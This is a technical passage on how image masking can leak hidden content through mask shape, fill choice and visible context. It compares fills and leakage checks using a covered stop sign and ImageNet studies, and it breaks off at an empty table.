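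Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it leaves visible. To show a leak, it is enough to find two inputs that have the same visible values under some mask, but for which the selector has different probabilities of choosing that mask. For example, a tool that masks the stop sign by outlining it leaks, because it would draw a triangle if a yield sign were there instead.

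This condition is stricter than claim 2, which concerns the mask alone. A box whose size is informative only when considered together with the visible signpost can satisfy claim 2 and still have label leakage.

They also describe a procedure guaranteed to meet the condition. It starts with everything hidden and reveals features in steps, basing each choice only on what is already visible and never hiding a feature again. This would not help anyone cover a particular sign, because the procedure cannot locate the sign without access to the hidden pixels. A mask that always covers the sign and leaves most of the scene visible has to depend on the sign's position.

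*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proved that selectors can leak in a broader set of cases. The result covers features that matter only through the range they fall in, and it applies to numerical predictions and any number of classes. In one example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot chocolate in cold weather and of iced drinks in warm weather. A selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means "warm". The predictions are just as good with one fewer feature, so this solution scores better on the training objective than one that keeps the temperature.

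Such a selector can hide the feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range, which was 50% of cases in the researchers' artificial data. Two existing methods hid the important feature nearly that often. INVASE kept it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. The proof shows only that a selector can do this, so these results are the evidence that ordinary training produces such selectors.

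They fix this by replacing each hidden value with a random draw from that feature's usual distribution, so that a missing temperature looks like an ordinary one. The important feature then survived in over 99% of cases, even when the features were strongly correlated. But the guarantee against leakage requires draws that fit the visible values, and they drew each feature separately. This is a more serious problem for photographs, because neighboring pixels tend to be similar. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, so drawing each pixel separately would fill the octagon with speckle that stands out against a smooth wall.

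Ellinson and colleagues say that an earlier method, REAL-X, avoids leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues say that no existing method could guarantee this. They disagree partly about where to look for the leak. REAL-X's selector receives the content it hides, so its masks may still encode that content. Its predictor is trained only on random masks, so it never learns to decode the selector's masks. Similarly, an image model may not use the information in the shape of an octagonal hole, even if a newly trained classifier would.

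### Whether the model uses the outline

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network. They took photographs that it classified correctly, masked the object along its outline, and counted how often the network still named the right class. They then cut each mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask had the same area and fill, but its outline no longer resembled the object. They tested both versions with black fill, grey fill and layer masking, which makes the network's layers work only from the visible region.

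On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object's own outline and the highest with the rearranged mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi take this wide gap as a sign that the network relied least on the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap was much smaller with black or grey fill, which suggests that the silhouette helped the network identify the hidden object. The fill's colour probably contributed too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. For some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher with the whole object covered than with the mask rearranged.

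An outline can also mislead. With a black fill, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse. Someone measuring how much the network relied on the bird would then attribute the error to the missing content instead of the mask.

One weakness of this comparison is that moving the quarters can uncover parts of the object. Exposing half a pizza raises accuracy whether or not the network uses outlines. Balasubramanian and Feizi reason that all three kinds of masking remove the same amount of content, so differences between them should reflect the outline. But the network may not use the uncovered parts equally well in each case. When they hid random patches in another experiment, the network performed much better with layer masking than with black or grey masking. The wide gap for layer masking may therefore come partly from better use of the parts that the rearranged mask exposed.

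In a cleaner version, the experimenter would keep the sign covered throughout, using an octagon, a circle, a triangle and a square in turn, each large enough to hide it, and compare the model's outputs. To keep the visible wall identical, they could cover the same large square area in grey every time and draw one of the four shapes inside it in black. If the model outputs "stop sign" more often for the octagon than for the other shapes, it is using the outline.

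A model's activations may contain the mask's outline even when the outline doesn't affect the output. Layer masking sets the hidden positions to zero inside the network, and the pattern of zeros is a copy of the mask, at least in the early layers. A probe could learn to recognise an octagon from that pattern.

### Training a classifier on the masks alone

The standard check for claim 2 is to try to predict the target property from the masks, without any pixel values. The following example applies this check to a collection of street photographs, each with one sign covered.

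1. Save each mask in the form the model receives, after any resizing or rounding to whole tokens. An octagon and a circle may cover exactly the same tokens.
2. Label each mask "stop sign" or "other sign", and use equal numbers of both. Otherwise a classifier can score well by always giving the commoner answer.
3. Put all photographs of the same junction in either the training set or the test set. A classifier that has memorised a junction's mask would otherwise appear to have learned something general.
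4. Train an image classifier on the masks. Train a simple one as well on just the width, height, area and centre of each mask, which shows whether size and position are enough.
5. Shuffle the labels and repeat the training several times. The scores should fall to about 50%, and their spread shows how far chance alone can move the result.

An accuracy clearly above the shuffled runs means that claim 2 fails. A bound that Rong and colleagues reproduce converts the accuracy into bits. For two equally common answers and an accuracy a of at least 50%,

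I(M; Y) ≥ 1 − H(a),

where H(a) is the uncertainty of a bet that wins with probability a. An accuracy of 90% means the masks carry at least 0.53 bits, and 60% means at least 0.03. The bound holds even if a better classifier exists, since a better one could only raise the minimum.

A score near 50% is weaker evidence. With 400 test masks, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a true accuracy of 53%. The classifier may also be too weak to find the pattern.

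*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter. They studied systems in which a phone or similar device runs the first layers of a network and sends only the strongest activations to a server. They kept 5% of the activations and tried to reconstruct the original picture from the positions of the kept values alone. They scored each reconstruction by its structural similarity to the original, with 1 meaning an exact copy.

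A decoder trained on example pictures scored 0.428 using only the positions of the activations the device had kept, almost the same as the 0.435 it scored with positions and values together. When the researchers moved the values to random positions, the score fell to 0.145, about the same as for random positions without any values. In this case, nearly all the recoverable information was in the original positions. But when the researchers searched for a matching picture without training a decoder, the score from the positions was only 0.059. Someone who relied on that search would have wrongly concluded that the positions were harmless.

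The same check works for text that accompanies an image. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) tests captions written from annotations of medical images. For one set of training images, a regression on the captions alone explained 77% of the variation in lesion size, while shuffled captions explained none of it. A "size-blind" version of the captions still explained 37%, so removing the obvious words did not remove all the information about size. A caption for the street photograph, such as "sign at the junction, partly hidden by a hedge", should be tested in the same way.

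The mask-only classifier cannot find clues that need both the mask and the visible scene. Finding those requires a classifier that receives both.

### Remedies and what they leave behind

Covering every sign with a box of the same size hides each sign's outline and size. The box has to fit the largest sign, so it also covers much of the image around a small one. For example, if the signs range from 20 to 120 pixels wide, a box of 120 by 120 pixels covers 36 times the area of the smallest sign. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a larger mask may cover things that should stay visible, such as the nose and ears around a pair of sunglasses. They also warn that a model may associate a rectangle with a particular class, such as "crate".

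The box's position can still reveal the type of sign. A box high above the middle of the road probably covers an overhead sign, which is unlikely to be a stop sign. Shifting the box by any random amount that keeps the sign covered obscures the sign's exact position but not its rough position. The experimenter can also select photographs so that stop signs and other signs appear equally often at each position, but this discards some photographs and balances only the features that the experimenter thought to measure.

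Widening a mask can cover hidden content that runs past its edges, as private values ran past their boxes in the tests by Moon and colleagues. But a uniform margin preserves much of the mask's shape. For example, a regular octagon 50 pixels wide leaves a triangle about 15 pixels long and high uncovered at each corner of its bounding box. Extending the mask by 20 pixels in every direction, with square corners, makes it 90 pixels wide but leaves the uncovered triangles the same size. They are less conspicuous beside the larger mask, but a classifier can still detect them.

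The mask also reveals the sign's size, because the margin adds the same 40 pixels to every width and a larger sign still has a larger mask. Choosing a different random margin for each side would make the size harder to infer, but would hide more of the scene. Masking the whole bounding box removes the octagonal outline completely, but still reveals the sign's proportions and position.

An experimenter can draw masks from a shared pool taken from other images, without regard to the type of sign, so that an octagonal mask is no more likely over a stop sign than over a yield sign. But each mask must still cover the sign it hides. If the experimenter rejects masks that are too small, the choice of mask depends on the sign again and reveals some information about it.

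In an illustrative example, a pool contains equal numbers of square masks 40, 80 and 120 pixels wide. Half the signs are stop signs, all 100 pixels wide, and the rest are all 30 pixels wide. Only the largest mask covers a stop sign, so every stop sign gets that one, while the other signs get each size a third of the time. A mask of 40 or 80 pixels therefore rules out a stop sign, and a mask of 120 pixels makes one 75% likely. The mask's size carries 0.46 bits of information about whether the sign is a stop sign, even though no mask has the outline of a sign. Using only masks large enough for every sign would solve this, but it has the same drawback as the fixed box.

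Moving the borrowed mask onto the sign also reveals the sign's position. Leaving the mask where it was in the other photograph avoids this, but it may then miss the sign altogether. Masking both the sign's own area and the borrowed shape always covers the whole sign, but disguises the octagon only where the borrowed shape extends past its edge. Any corners still visible in the combined outline may reveal the octagon.

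*Random masks.* If a coin flip decides whether to hide each patch, the mask contains no information about the sign. It also meets the stricter condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues, because no pixel value affects which patches are hidden. But such a mask rarely hides a whole sign. A sign that spans four by four patches is completely hidden only one time in 65,536. Hiding each patch with a probability of 90% raises this to about 19%, but leaves only a tenth of the scene visible on average.

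Keeping only the random masks that cover the sign reintroduces a clue to its position, because each of them has a solid hidden block where the sign stands. The block's size is also a clue, because a larger sign needs a larger block. Random masks are therefore better suited to training an evaluator, as in the MNIST experiment, than to hiding a chosen object.

Because each remedy changes the masks, the mask-only classifier should be rerun on the final masks. If it still beats chance and the remaining leak is impractical to remove, its score becomes the baseline for later tests. A classifier trained on the masked photographs must beat that baseline before anyone can attribute its success to the visible scene.

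## Choosing what replaces the hidden region

After choosing the mask, the experimenter has to fill the hidden region or have the model process the image without it. This choice affects how easily a model can detect the mask, and some fills reintroduce hidden content. It also affects how much the result differs from an ordinary photograph, and therefore how much missingness bias it causes.

### Why no fill is neutral

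An image model receives black as a colour rather than as missing content, and it has learned to associate that colour with tyres, cats and night skies. Other simple fills have the same problem. Jain and colleagues compared black with the average colour of their image collection, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. A ResNet-50's predictions drifted in much the same way with all four. A heavy blur caused less drift but left some content in place, and the researchers could still roughly recognise images that they had blurred completely.

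A flat fill also creates an edge that was not in the scene. Convolutional networks respond strongly to this edge because many of their filters detect sudden changes in brightness. A simple filter of this kind subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. It gives 0 across a plain wall of brightness 200, −200 where a black box begins, and −80 where a grey box of brightness 120 begins.

The arrangement of the hidden patches matters too, because scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid a growing share of the 16-by-16-pixel patches in a photograph, plotted a ResNet-50's accuracy against that share, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 would mean perfect accuracy no matter how much they hid.

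| Fill | Random patches | Most important patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

With black or grey fill, hiding random patches did more damage than hiding the most important ones. Lost content cannot explain this. The important patches tend to form one solid region, while random ones form the maze pattern. With layer masking, hiding the most important patches did more damage, as expected. A single covered sign is also a solid block, so the difference between fills should be smaller for it than for random patches.

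### Two errors in a removal check

Covering part of an image in black may change a model's answer by itself. If a model stops answering "stop sign" when the sign is blacked out, that doesn't prove it has lost the information about the sign. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* gives a medical example. A vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour in view.

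The error can be large. Rong and colleagues filled half of each CIFAR-10 image with the average colour, choosing the pixels that one attribution method ranked as most important. The original classifier's accuracy fell to 15%, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. A new classifier trained on images filled in the same way reached 75%, so the images still contained much of the information about the class, in the visible pixels or in the pattern of the mask.

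The experimenter can separate the two causes by putting the same black block on parts of the photograph that don't matter to the answer. If the output changes as much there, the original change is weak evidence that hiding the sign mattered. Jain and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a ResNet-50 and found that hiding random regions changed its predictions about as often as hiding the regions an explanation method had ranked most important.

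The opposite error is to mistake the fill for the hidden object. One example is the prairie grouse that the network classified as a black grouse under a black fill. Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that it classified bee-eaters, which are colourful, as kites or vultures. The network still predicted a bird, partly because of the colour the researchers had added. In a check on whether the bird had been removed, this would look like a failure to remove it, and red would be the worst fill for a stop sign for the same reason.

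Repeating the test with several fill colours exposes this error, because only the fill changes between runs. Jain and colleagues used eight colours with LIME, a method that hides regions in many random combinations and scores each region by its effect on the output. For the ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under two different colours agreed little more than random rankings would.

### Plain colours and noise

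A constant colour cannot carry hidden content if the experimenter chooses it in advance. *Mask What Matters* (2026), which masks objects to reduce object hallucination in vision-language models, instead defines its fill as the mean colour of all pixels in the image, including those under the mask. If the mask hid a 50 by 50 pixel sign in a 224 by 224 pixel image, changing the sign from black to white would shift the fill by about 13 brightness levels out of 255. A swap test would catch this shift, and averaging over only the visible pixels or over a whole image collection would avoid it.

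Even "black" needs care. Most image models rescale each colour channel before the first layer by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Black then becomes

b = −mean / standard deviation,

which is about −2.12 for a red channel with a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. Writing zeros into the image after the rescaling produces the average colour, a mid-grey, so two people who both report a "zero fill" may have used different colours.

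*Mitigating representation bias caused by missing pixels in methane plume detection* (Wąsala, Maasakkers et al., 2025) compares simple ways to fill missing pixels, using 9,046 satellite images. Clouds and water leave gaps in the images, and images with plumes tended to have fewer gaps, so the amount of missing data predicted the label. The researchers trained networks with four fills: zero, each channel's median, random noise around that median, and values drawn at random from the same image's valid pixels.

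When the gaps were filled with zeros, a simple six-layer network found plumes 32 percentage points less often in images with many gaps than in images with few. The difference was 12 points with the median, 13 with noise and 6 with sampled pixels. Some difference is reasonable, because an image with more valid pixels has more room for a plume. Overall accuracy was 73% or 74% with all four fills, so it did not reveal the bias. In a second network, which had a separate branch for each data source, the choice of fill mattered much less, and the differences ranged from 7 to 14 points.

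Noise and sampled pixels were not significantly better than the median. A median fill leaves a patch as uniform as a zero fill does, so a smaller bias is not evidence that the mask has become hard to detect.

### Filling from the neighbours

Noisy linear imputation, the fill that Rong and colleagues designed, makes use of the similarity between neighbouring pixels. It sets each hidden pixel to a weighted average of the eight around it:

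F = ⅙ (N + E + S + W) + ¹⁄₁₂ (NE + SE + SW + NW).

Here F is the filled value, N is the pixel above, E is the pixel to the right, and the other neighbours are likewise named by compass direction. Direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones, and the eight weights add up to 1. If a single hidden pixel has three pixels of brightness 200 on its left, three of 180 on its right, and pixels of 190 directly above and below, the formula gives 190. In a larger hole, most neighbours are hidden too, so each hidden pixel contributes one equation, with visible pixels as known numbers, and a computer solves all the equations together.

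The last step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without it, every filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted average of its neighbours, and a network could learn to detect that pattern.

The fill uses only visible pixels, so it passes a swap test unless something has smeared the sign into the edge pixels. It also disrupts the classifier less than a flat colour does. When Rong and colleagues hid the same half of each CIFAR-10 image, the original classifier scored 46% with this fill and 15% with the average colour.

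This averaging method works less well on large holes. An average always falls between the darkest and brightest values that went into it, so the method fills a hole with a smooth gradient between its edges. The result looks natural when the missing pixels are scattered, but a sign 50 pixels wide in front of a hedge would become a blurry octagon without leaves. Rong and colleagues also found that their filled images became blurrier as they removed more pixels, so their success on small images with many separate gaps may not carry over to one large hole.

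### Looking for seams with an imputation predictor

Rong and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers, which they call an imputation predictor, to distinguish filled pixels from original ones. It made far more errors when the pixels were filled by noisy linear imputation than when they were filled with a constant colour, and it made the most errors when a generative network filled them.

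For the street photographs, the check could run as follows.

1. Take photographs and cover regions of the same sizes and shapes as the real masks, but at random positions, many of them without a sign. Otherwise the predictor may learn to find places where signs usually stand.
2. Apply the fill exactly as in the main experiment, including any later resizing or compression.
3. Train the predictor on some photographs and test it on others.
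4. Average its accuracy on filled pixels with its accuracy on original ones. A box of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5% of a picture of 224 by 224, so a predictor that labels everything "original" would be right 95% of the time without finding anything.
5. Map the pixels that it identifies. A ring along the border suggests a boundary artefact, such as a jump in colour, while hits throughout the region suggest the wrong texture.

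A low score is convincing only if the predictor is good at detecting masks. Its three layers use windows of 3 by 3 pixels, so each decision depends on an area of 7 by 7 pixels, which is large enough to reveal a seam but too small to reveal that a signpost ends in mid-air. Any fill that covers a whole object should therefore be tested again with a larger network. Even a perfect result would show only that the mask is undetectable, since the predictor does not check what the fill depicts.

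### Layer masking step by step

Convolutional networks need a complete grid, so they cannot skip the hidden positions. Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking carries the mask through the network along with the image. The mask, m, is a grid that is 1 at visible positions and 0 at hidden ones, the reverse of M. For a layer with k by k windows, the method has these steps.

1. Multiply the layer's input by m, which sets every hidden value to zero.
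2. Take the hidden positions that touch the visible region and give each one the average of its visible neighbours.
3. Treat this new ring as visible and repeat step 2, until the padding is k positions wide.
4. Run the layer on the padded input.
5. Compute the mask for the output. An output position counts as visible if its window contained at least one position that was visible before the padding.
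6. Pass the output and the new mask to the next layer, and start again at step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are the neighbour padding. Where the hidden region borders a wall of brightness 200, the padding sets the first of its rings to 200 and then the next, so there is no sudden drop in brightness for the filters to respond to. When Balasubramanian and Feizi left the hidden region at zero, strong activations appeared along its edge.

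Step 5, mask propagation, keeps results from windows that straddle the edge of the hole, because discarding them at every layer would quickly shrink the visible region. In a plain stack of layers, the hole therefore shrinks, and a small one may close. ResNets also add the outputs of parallel branches. A position stays visible after this addition only if it is visible in both branches, which largely preserves the hole. The network averages only the visible positions before the final classification.

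Most of the benefit comes from the neighbour padding, because carrying the mask through the layers did little until the padding removed the artificial edge. Averaged over several ways of choosing the regions, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.440 for grey fill, 0.450 for layer masking with zeros in the hole, and 0.560 for layer masking with neighbour padding.

The best choice also depends on the network's training. For a ResNet-50 that had often received images with grey patches during training, grey scored 0.723 on random patches and layer masking only 0.605. That network was used to grey, but it could still use the outline of a grey patch as a clue.

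### Whether these methods hide the mask

Vision transformers don't need a fill, because the experimenter can drop the hidden tokens. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that this makes a transformer completely insensitive to the fill's colour and the mask's shape. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) also drop tokens, removing one at a time to measure its influence. They argue that the shortened input stays within the model's natural input space.

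Dropping the tokens guarantees the claim about colour, because the hidden region's colour never enters the model, but not the claim about shape, because the remaining tokens keep their positions. Even in a photograph of a plain wall, dropping an octagonal group of tokens leaves a different set of positions from dropping a square group, so the activations can differ although the visible scene is the same.

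Coarse tokens blur the outline somewhat, but they don't hide the region's size or position. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of it lies under the mask, so an octagon 50 pixels wide becomes a block of about four by four tokens, perhaps with a corner or two missing. In models that combine images and text, even the length of the input reveals the size. *SpurLens* had to give Qwen2-VL's input processor the number of remaining image tokens so it could reserve the right number of places among the words.

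With layer masking on the plain wall, the padding instead continues the wall into the hole, so every visible position gets nearly the same value and the final average is nearly the same whatever the hole's shape. The output can therefore barely depend on the mask even though the layers before it contain an octagon of zeros. On an ordinary street scene, the padding only approximates what the edge should look like, so traces of the boundary remain in the visible positions too.

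Whether dropping tokens removes missingness bias is a separate question, because a gap can be detectable in a model's activations without distorting its predictions. The evidence is mostly favourable. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a small vision transformer, its predictions stayed the same or changed to related classes, even with large parts of the image missing. Kang and colleagues show eight partly masked photographs that transformers still classified correctly without the hidden tokens, while a ResNet-50 classified a panda as a soccer ball and a corgi as a doormat. Eight selected examples are weak evidence, though, and the comparison changes both the network and the masking method. In Jain and colleagues' tests, blacking out pixels affected the transformer far less than a ResNet, and dropping tokens instead reduced the effect further.

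*Missingness Bias Calibration* found a less favourable case. It measures the bias by comparing how often a model gives each answer c on masked and on clean images:

D = Σ p_masked(c) log [p_masked(c) / p_clean(c)].

A value of 0 means the masks did not change the overall mix of answers. In one of its three tests on medical images, a vision transformer scored 0.170 with black patches and 0.150 when its attention skipped those patches instead. Anyone who drops tokens should therefore measure the bias in the model they are using. The masks have to be placed at random, because covering every stop sign should make "stop sign" a less common answer even without any bias.

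### Generated fills and the return of the hidden object

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden region with plausible content. It produces the most natural images and often removes an object convincingly. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that classifiers recognised photographs three times as well when the main object was blurred or greyed out as when it was inpainted away. Some of that difference is probably because a grey shape preserves the object's outline.

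The generator may paint the hidden object back. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal*, describe two errors that current diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps, make when filling a hole. They may add an unrelated object, or they may paint something that fits the mask's outline, including the object the user wanted to remove. For example, an octagonal hole on top of a post may lead the model to paint a stop sign.

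If a generator fills the masked region with a stop sign, the result passes the swap test because the generator receives the visible scene, the mask and a random seed, but not the hidden pixels. It produces the same picture whether the mask covered a stop sign, a yield sign or a checkerboard, so every activation stays the same. But the image model then processes a complete stop sign in the right place.

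Although the painted sign adds no new information, it makes existing clues easier to use. In the earlier example with a plain box, a stop line was visible in 80% of the photographs with a stop sign and in 20% of the others. Suppose the generator paints a stop sign whenever there is a stop line. A model that ignores road markings would score 50% by guessing when the plain box is used, but it can score 80% after the inpainting by recognising signs.

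*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes the same trade-off. It argues that only a perfect inpainter could hide the mask completely, and that the painted content would add information about the class. An imputation predictor measures whether the mask can be detected, so it would miss this added information.

Some object removers also break claim 1. *SmartEraser* (2025) keeps the hidden region in the generator's input so that the generator can identify what to remove and is less likely to paint it again. Yuan and colleagues likewise feed the original image to the module that guides their generator. This is sensible for photo editing, but in a removal check the fill may then depend on the hidden pixels, so a swap test has to include the generator.

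Several precautions reduce these risks.

- Black out the region before the generator receives the image, and use the same neutral text prompt for every photograph. "Remove the stop sign" gives the answer away.
- Use a large rectangle in place of the outline. Yuan and colleagues train their generator to produce similar results for the original mask, a widened one, and a rectangle or random shape that covers it. Their scores for image quality mostly improved, but they did not count how often removed objects came back.
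- Compare the pixels outside the mask with the original. *OmniPaint* (2025) may adjust the surroundings to make an edit look seamless, so the visible scene no longer stays fixed.
- Generate several fills with different seeds and inspect them all for signs. Rejecting every fill that contains a sign is safe if the rule is the same for all photographs. Applying it only where the original was a stop sign would make the choice depend on the hidden content.

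*OmniPaint* also offers an automatic check for new objects. It divides the finished picture into segments, finds those entirely inside the former hole, and compares their features with those of neighbouring segments. A segment that differs strongly from its neighbours suggests a new object. The check does not identify the object, so a sign detector or a person still has to decide whether it is a stop sign.

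| Fill | Direct leakage | Visibility of the mask | Unnaturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | None if chosen in advance | Obvious | High, above all for scattered patches |
| Random noise | None if it ignores hidden pixels | Obvious on smooth surfaces | High |
| Noisy linear imputation | None if the edge pixels are clean | Low for small gaps, higher for large holes | Moderate |
| Inpainting | None if the generator never receives the hidden pixels | Lowest | Lowest, but the object may return |
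| Token dropping | None if done before the first layer | The missing positions reveal it | Low in most tests |
| Layer masking | None | Zeros inside the network reveal it | Low, unless training favoured another fill |

A rectangle in a fixed grey is the easiest fill to audit for the covered stop sign. The same grey rectangle placed elsewhere in the scene serves as a control. A second run that drops the hidden region's tokens, or fills the region with an inpainting that has been inspected, shows whether the result depends on the grey.

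### Correcting the output instead of the image

*Missingness Bias Calibration* leaves the masked image as it is and corrects the model's answers. Its method, MCal, takes the list z of scores that a classifier gives to the possible answers and replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b.

The researchers choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected scores for a masked image match the model's answer for the unmasked image. They recommend a separate correction for each share of hidden patches, because the bias grows as more patches are hidden. The classifier does not change. In the medical test where skipping patches left a bias of 0.150, MCal reduced it to 0.009 and improved accuracy at every level of masking.

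MCal is useful for explaining predictions, but it cannot show that masking removed anything. It changes only the final scores, so every earlier activation is the same with and without it. A correction can remove "stop sign" from the answers while leaving in place whatever the model computed about the sign. If W is invertible, even the corrected scores carry the same information as the original ones, because z = W⁻¹(R(z) − b).

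MCal is also trained to reproduce the answer for the clean image. If the training images all have their signs covered, it learns to restore "stop sign" from whatever clues remain, which is the opposite of what the masking was for. Its success with the brain scans also suggests that a wrong answer on a masked image is weak evidence that the hidden content is gone. If a simple reweighting of the scores turns "healthy" back into "tumour", the scores still contained evidence of the tumour.

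## What the visible surroundings reveal

Suppose a grey square of fixed size and position covers the stop sign, so neither the hidden pixels nor the mask reveals anything about it. A model may still infer the sign from the white line across the lane and the junction ahead. Changing the fill cannot prevent this context inference while those clues remain visible.

Context inference complicates every other check, because a model that still predicts the masked stop sign may be either inferring it from the visible junction or using leaked information about the sign. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of how well the junction alone predicts the sign.

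### The context baseline

The context baseline is the best prediction of the target property that anyone could make from the visible content alone. As an accuracy, it is

B = Σ p(v) max p(y | v),

where the sum runs over all possible scenes v, and the maximum picks the likelier answer y for each scene. In bits, the baseline is I(V; Y). In the earlier illustrative case, where a stop line is visible in 80% of the photographs with a stop sign and 20% of the others, B is 80% and I(V; Y) is 0.28 bits.

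Information beyond context is what the activations add for someone who already has the visible content:

I(A; Y | V) = H(Y | V) − H(Y | V, A).

If the hidden pixels have no influence and the prompt is the same for every photograph, this quantity cannot exceed I(M; Y | V), the information the mask gives about Y beyond what the visible scene gives. This bound is zero when the mask is a square of fixed size and position, so any information beyond context would then have to come from direct leakage.

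Subtracting one accuracy from another does not measure this quantity. Suppose a faulty blur leaves a trace of the sign's colour in the activations, and the trace alone identifies stop signs 70% of the time (again an illustrative number). The trace adds 0.08 bits, but it may look harmless because its accuracy is below the 80% baseline. Combining the two clues doesn't raise the accuracy either, as with the octagonal masks and the stop line.

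For real photographs, nobody knows exactly how well the hidden content can be predicted from the visible surroundings. A trained classifier gives only a lower bound on this baseline, since a better classifier might find clues that the first one missed. If the estimate is too low, information inferred from the surroundings will look like a leak through the mask.

Someone who can't tell what is missing from a masked photograph has learned little about what a network could infer. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2017), Zhu, Xie and Yuille trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs with a black box over every labelled object. It picked the right class out of 1,000 for 14.4% of the test images, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With the classes merged into 127 broader ones, the network scored 41.7% and human volunteers 18.4%. However, the volunteers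 judged only 256 images and had no comparable training, and the boxes still showed each object's size and proportions.

The same experiment shows that a model can use much less information than the context contains. An AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs scored 3.8% on the blacked-out images, about a quarter of the specially trained one's score.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) report the most detailed measurements of this kind in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), so random guessing would be 11.1% accurate. Each class had 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They then hid the objects in three ways and trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

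| What the network receives | Trained on the same version | Trained on unmodified photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photograph | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Object's silhouette in black | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| Object's bounding box in black | 54.3% | 32.9% |
| Bounding box filled with tiled background | 50.3% | 40.5% |

For the tiled version, the researchers took the largest rectangular strip of background outside the box, repeated it to cover a whole image, and used that image to fill the box. They avoided generative inpainting because it might recreate the object.

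The tiled score is the closest of the three to a context baseline, and it suggests that the network can identify the class from the background alone about half the time. The fill adds nothing from under the mask, but its seams may still show where the box was, so some of the 50.3% could come from the box's size and position. The score could also understate what the backgrounds reveal, since a better network might extract more from them.

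The two columns rank the box fills differently. A network trained on black boxes does slightly better than one trained on tiled boxes, perhaps because a black box's dimensions are easy to see. The network trained on ordinary photographs does almost eight points worse with black boxes than with tiled ones. Black boxes leave at least as much usable information here, but they disrupt a network that never saw them in training. Estimating the context baseline by running an ordinary network on black boxes would give 32.9%, which is far too low.

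The object's shape probably accounts for part of the 16.6-point gap between silhouettes and black boxes, but the two versions also hide different amounts of background. A box covers everything inside the rectangle, including any grass, water or carpet that a silhouette would leave visible. The difference is small for a stop sign, because an octagon fills 83% of its box, but a heron or a guitar lying at an angle may fill less than half.

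The silhouettes also came from GrabCut, a program that automatically separates an object from its background and sometimes misses a part. An ear or a wheel left outside the black area would identify the class without shape or context. Xiao and colleagues removed the worst outlines by hand, but only from the test images. A fairer comparison would fill the whole box with grey in both versions and draw the black silhouette inside it in only one, so that both show the same background.

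#### How much the box gives away

Xiao and colleagues tried to estimate how much a box reveals through its size. They trained a network only on foregrounds, with black everywhere else, and tested it on the background-only images. The network had not learned which backgrounds go with which classes, so they attribute its score of about 23% to the size of the box. A network trained on objects with randomly assigned backgrounds scored about 15%. They suggest it scored lower because object size is harder to measure against a busy background.

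If the box's size explained the 23%, hiding the box should lower the score considerably, but the network scored 23.6% with black boxes and 22.6% with tiled ones. This is indirect evidence against that explanation, and the tiles may have hidden the box badly. GrabCut may also have left scraps of real background around the training objects, from which the network learned a little context. Neither network was trained to use box size, so a classifier trained on the boxes alone, with no pixels, might score higher than both.

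#### A discrepancy in the larger-data result

The researchers also trained a network on about four times as many photographs of the same nine classes. In their results table, it scored 55.8% on silhouettes and 34.0% on black boxes, a gap of 21.8 points. In the text, the researchers give the gap as "about 13%", but they were probably describing the 13.6-point rise in the silhouette score with the extra data, from 42.2% to 55.8%, so the table is the safer source.

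Their conclusion that more data helps a network use an object's shape still holds after the correction. The extra photographs raised the black-box score by only about one point, so the network learned to use something that silhouettes show and boxes hide. That could be the outline, but it could also be the strip of background next to the object or an ear that the mask left uncovered.

### Newer models and finer classes

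Context looks powerful when there are only nine broad classes, because a watery background is enough to suggest "fish". Naming one of 1,000 classes from the background is much harder. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) used a generative model, supervised by people, to paint the objects out of 1,137 ImageNet photographs. Given only the background, six representative networks identified the original class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Across all 35 models tested, the right class was among the top five answers up to about 40% of the time.

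About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the hidden one, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance. The researchers measured how similar two classes are by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognise them. For the street photograph, a model could therefore fail to infer "stop sign" but still infer "some kind of traffic sign", which a check that counts only exact answers would miss.

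A self-supervised model can do better than this. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole labelled object with ImageNet's average colour in 12,419 photographs. They tested vision transformers that had learned from images without labels, each with a simple classifier trained on top.

| Model | Full photograph | Object hidden | Only the object visible |
|---|---|---|---|
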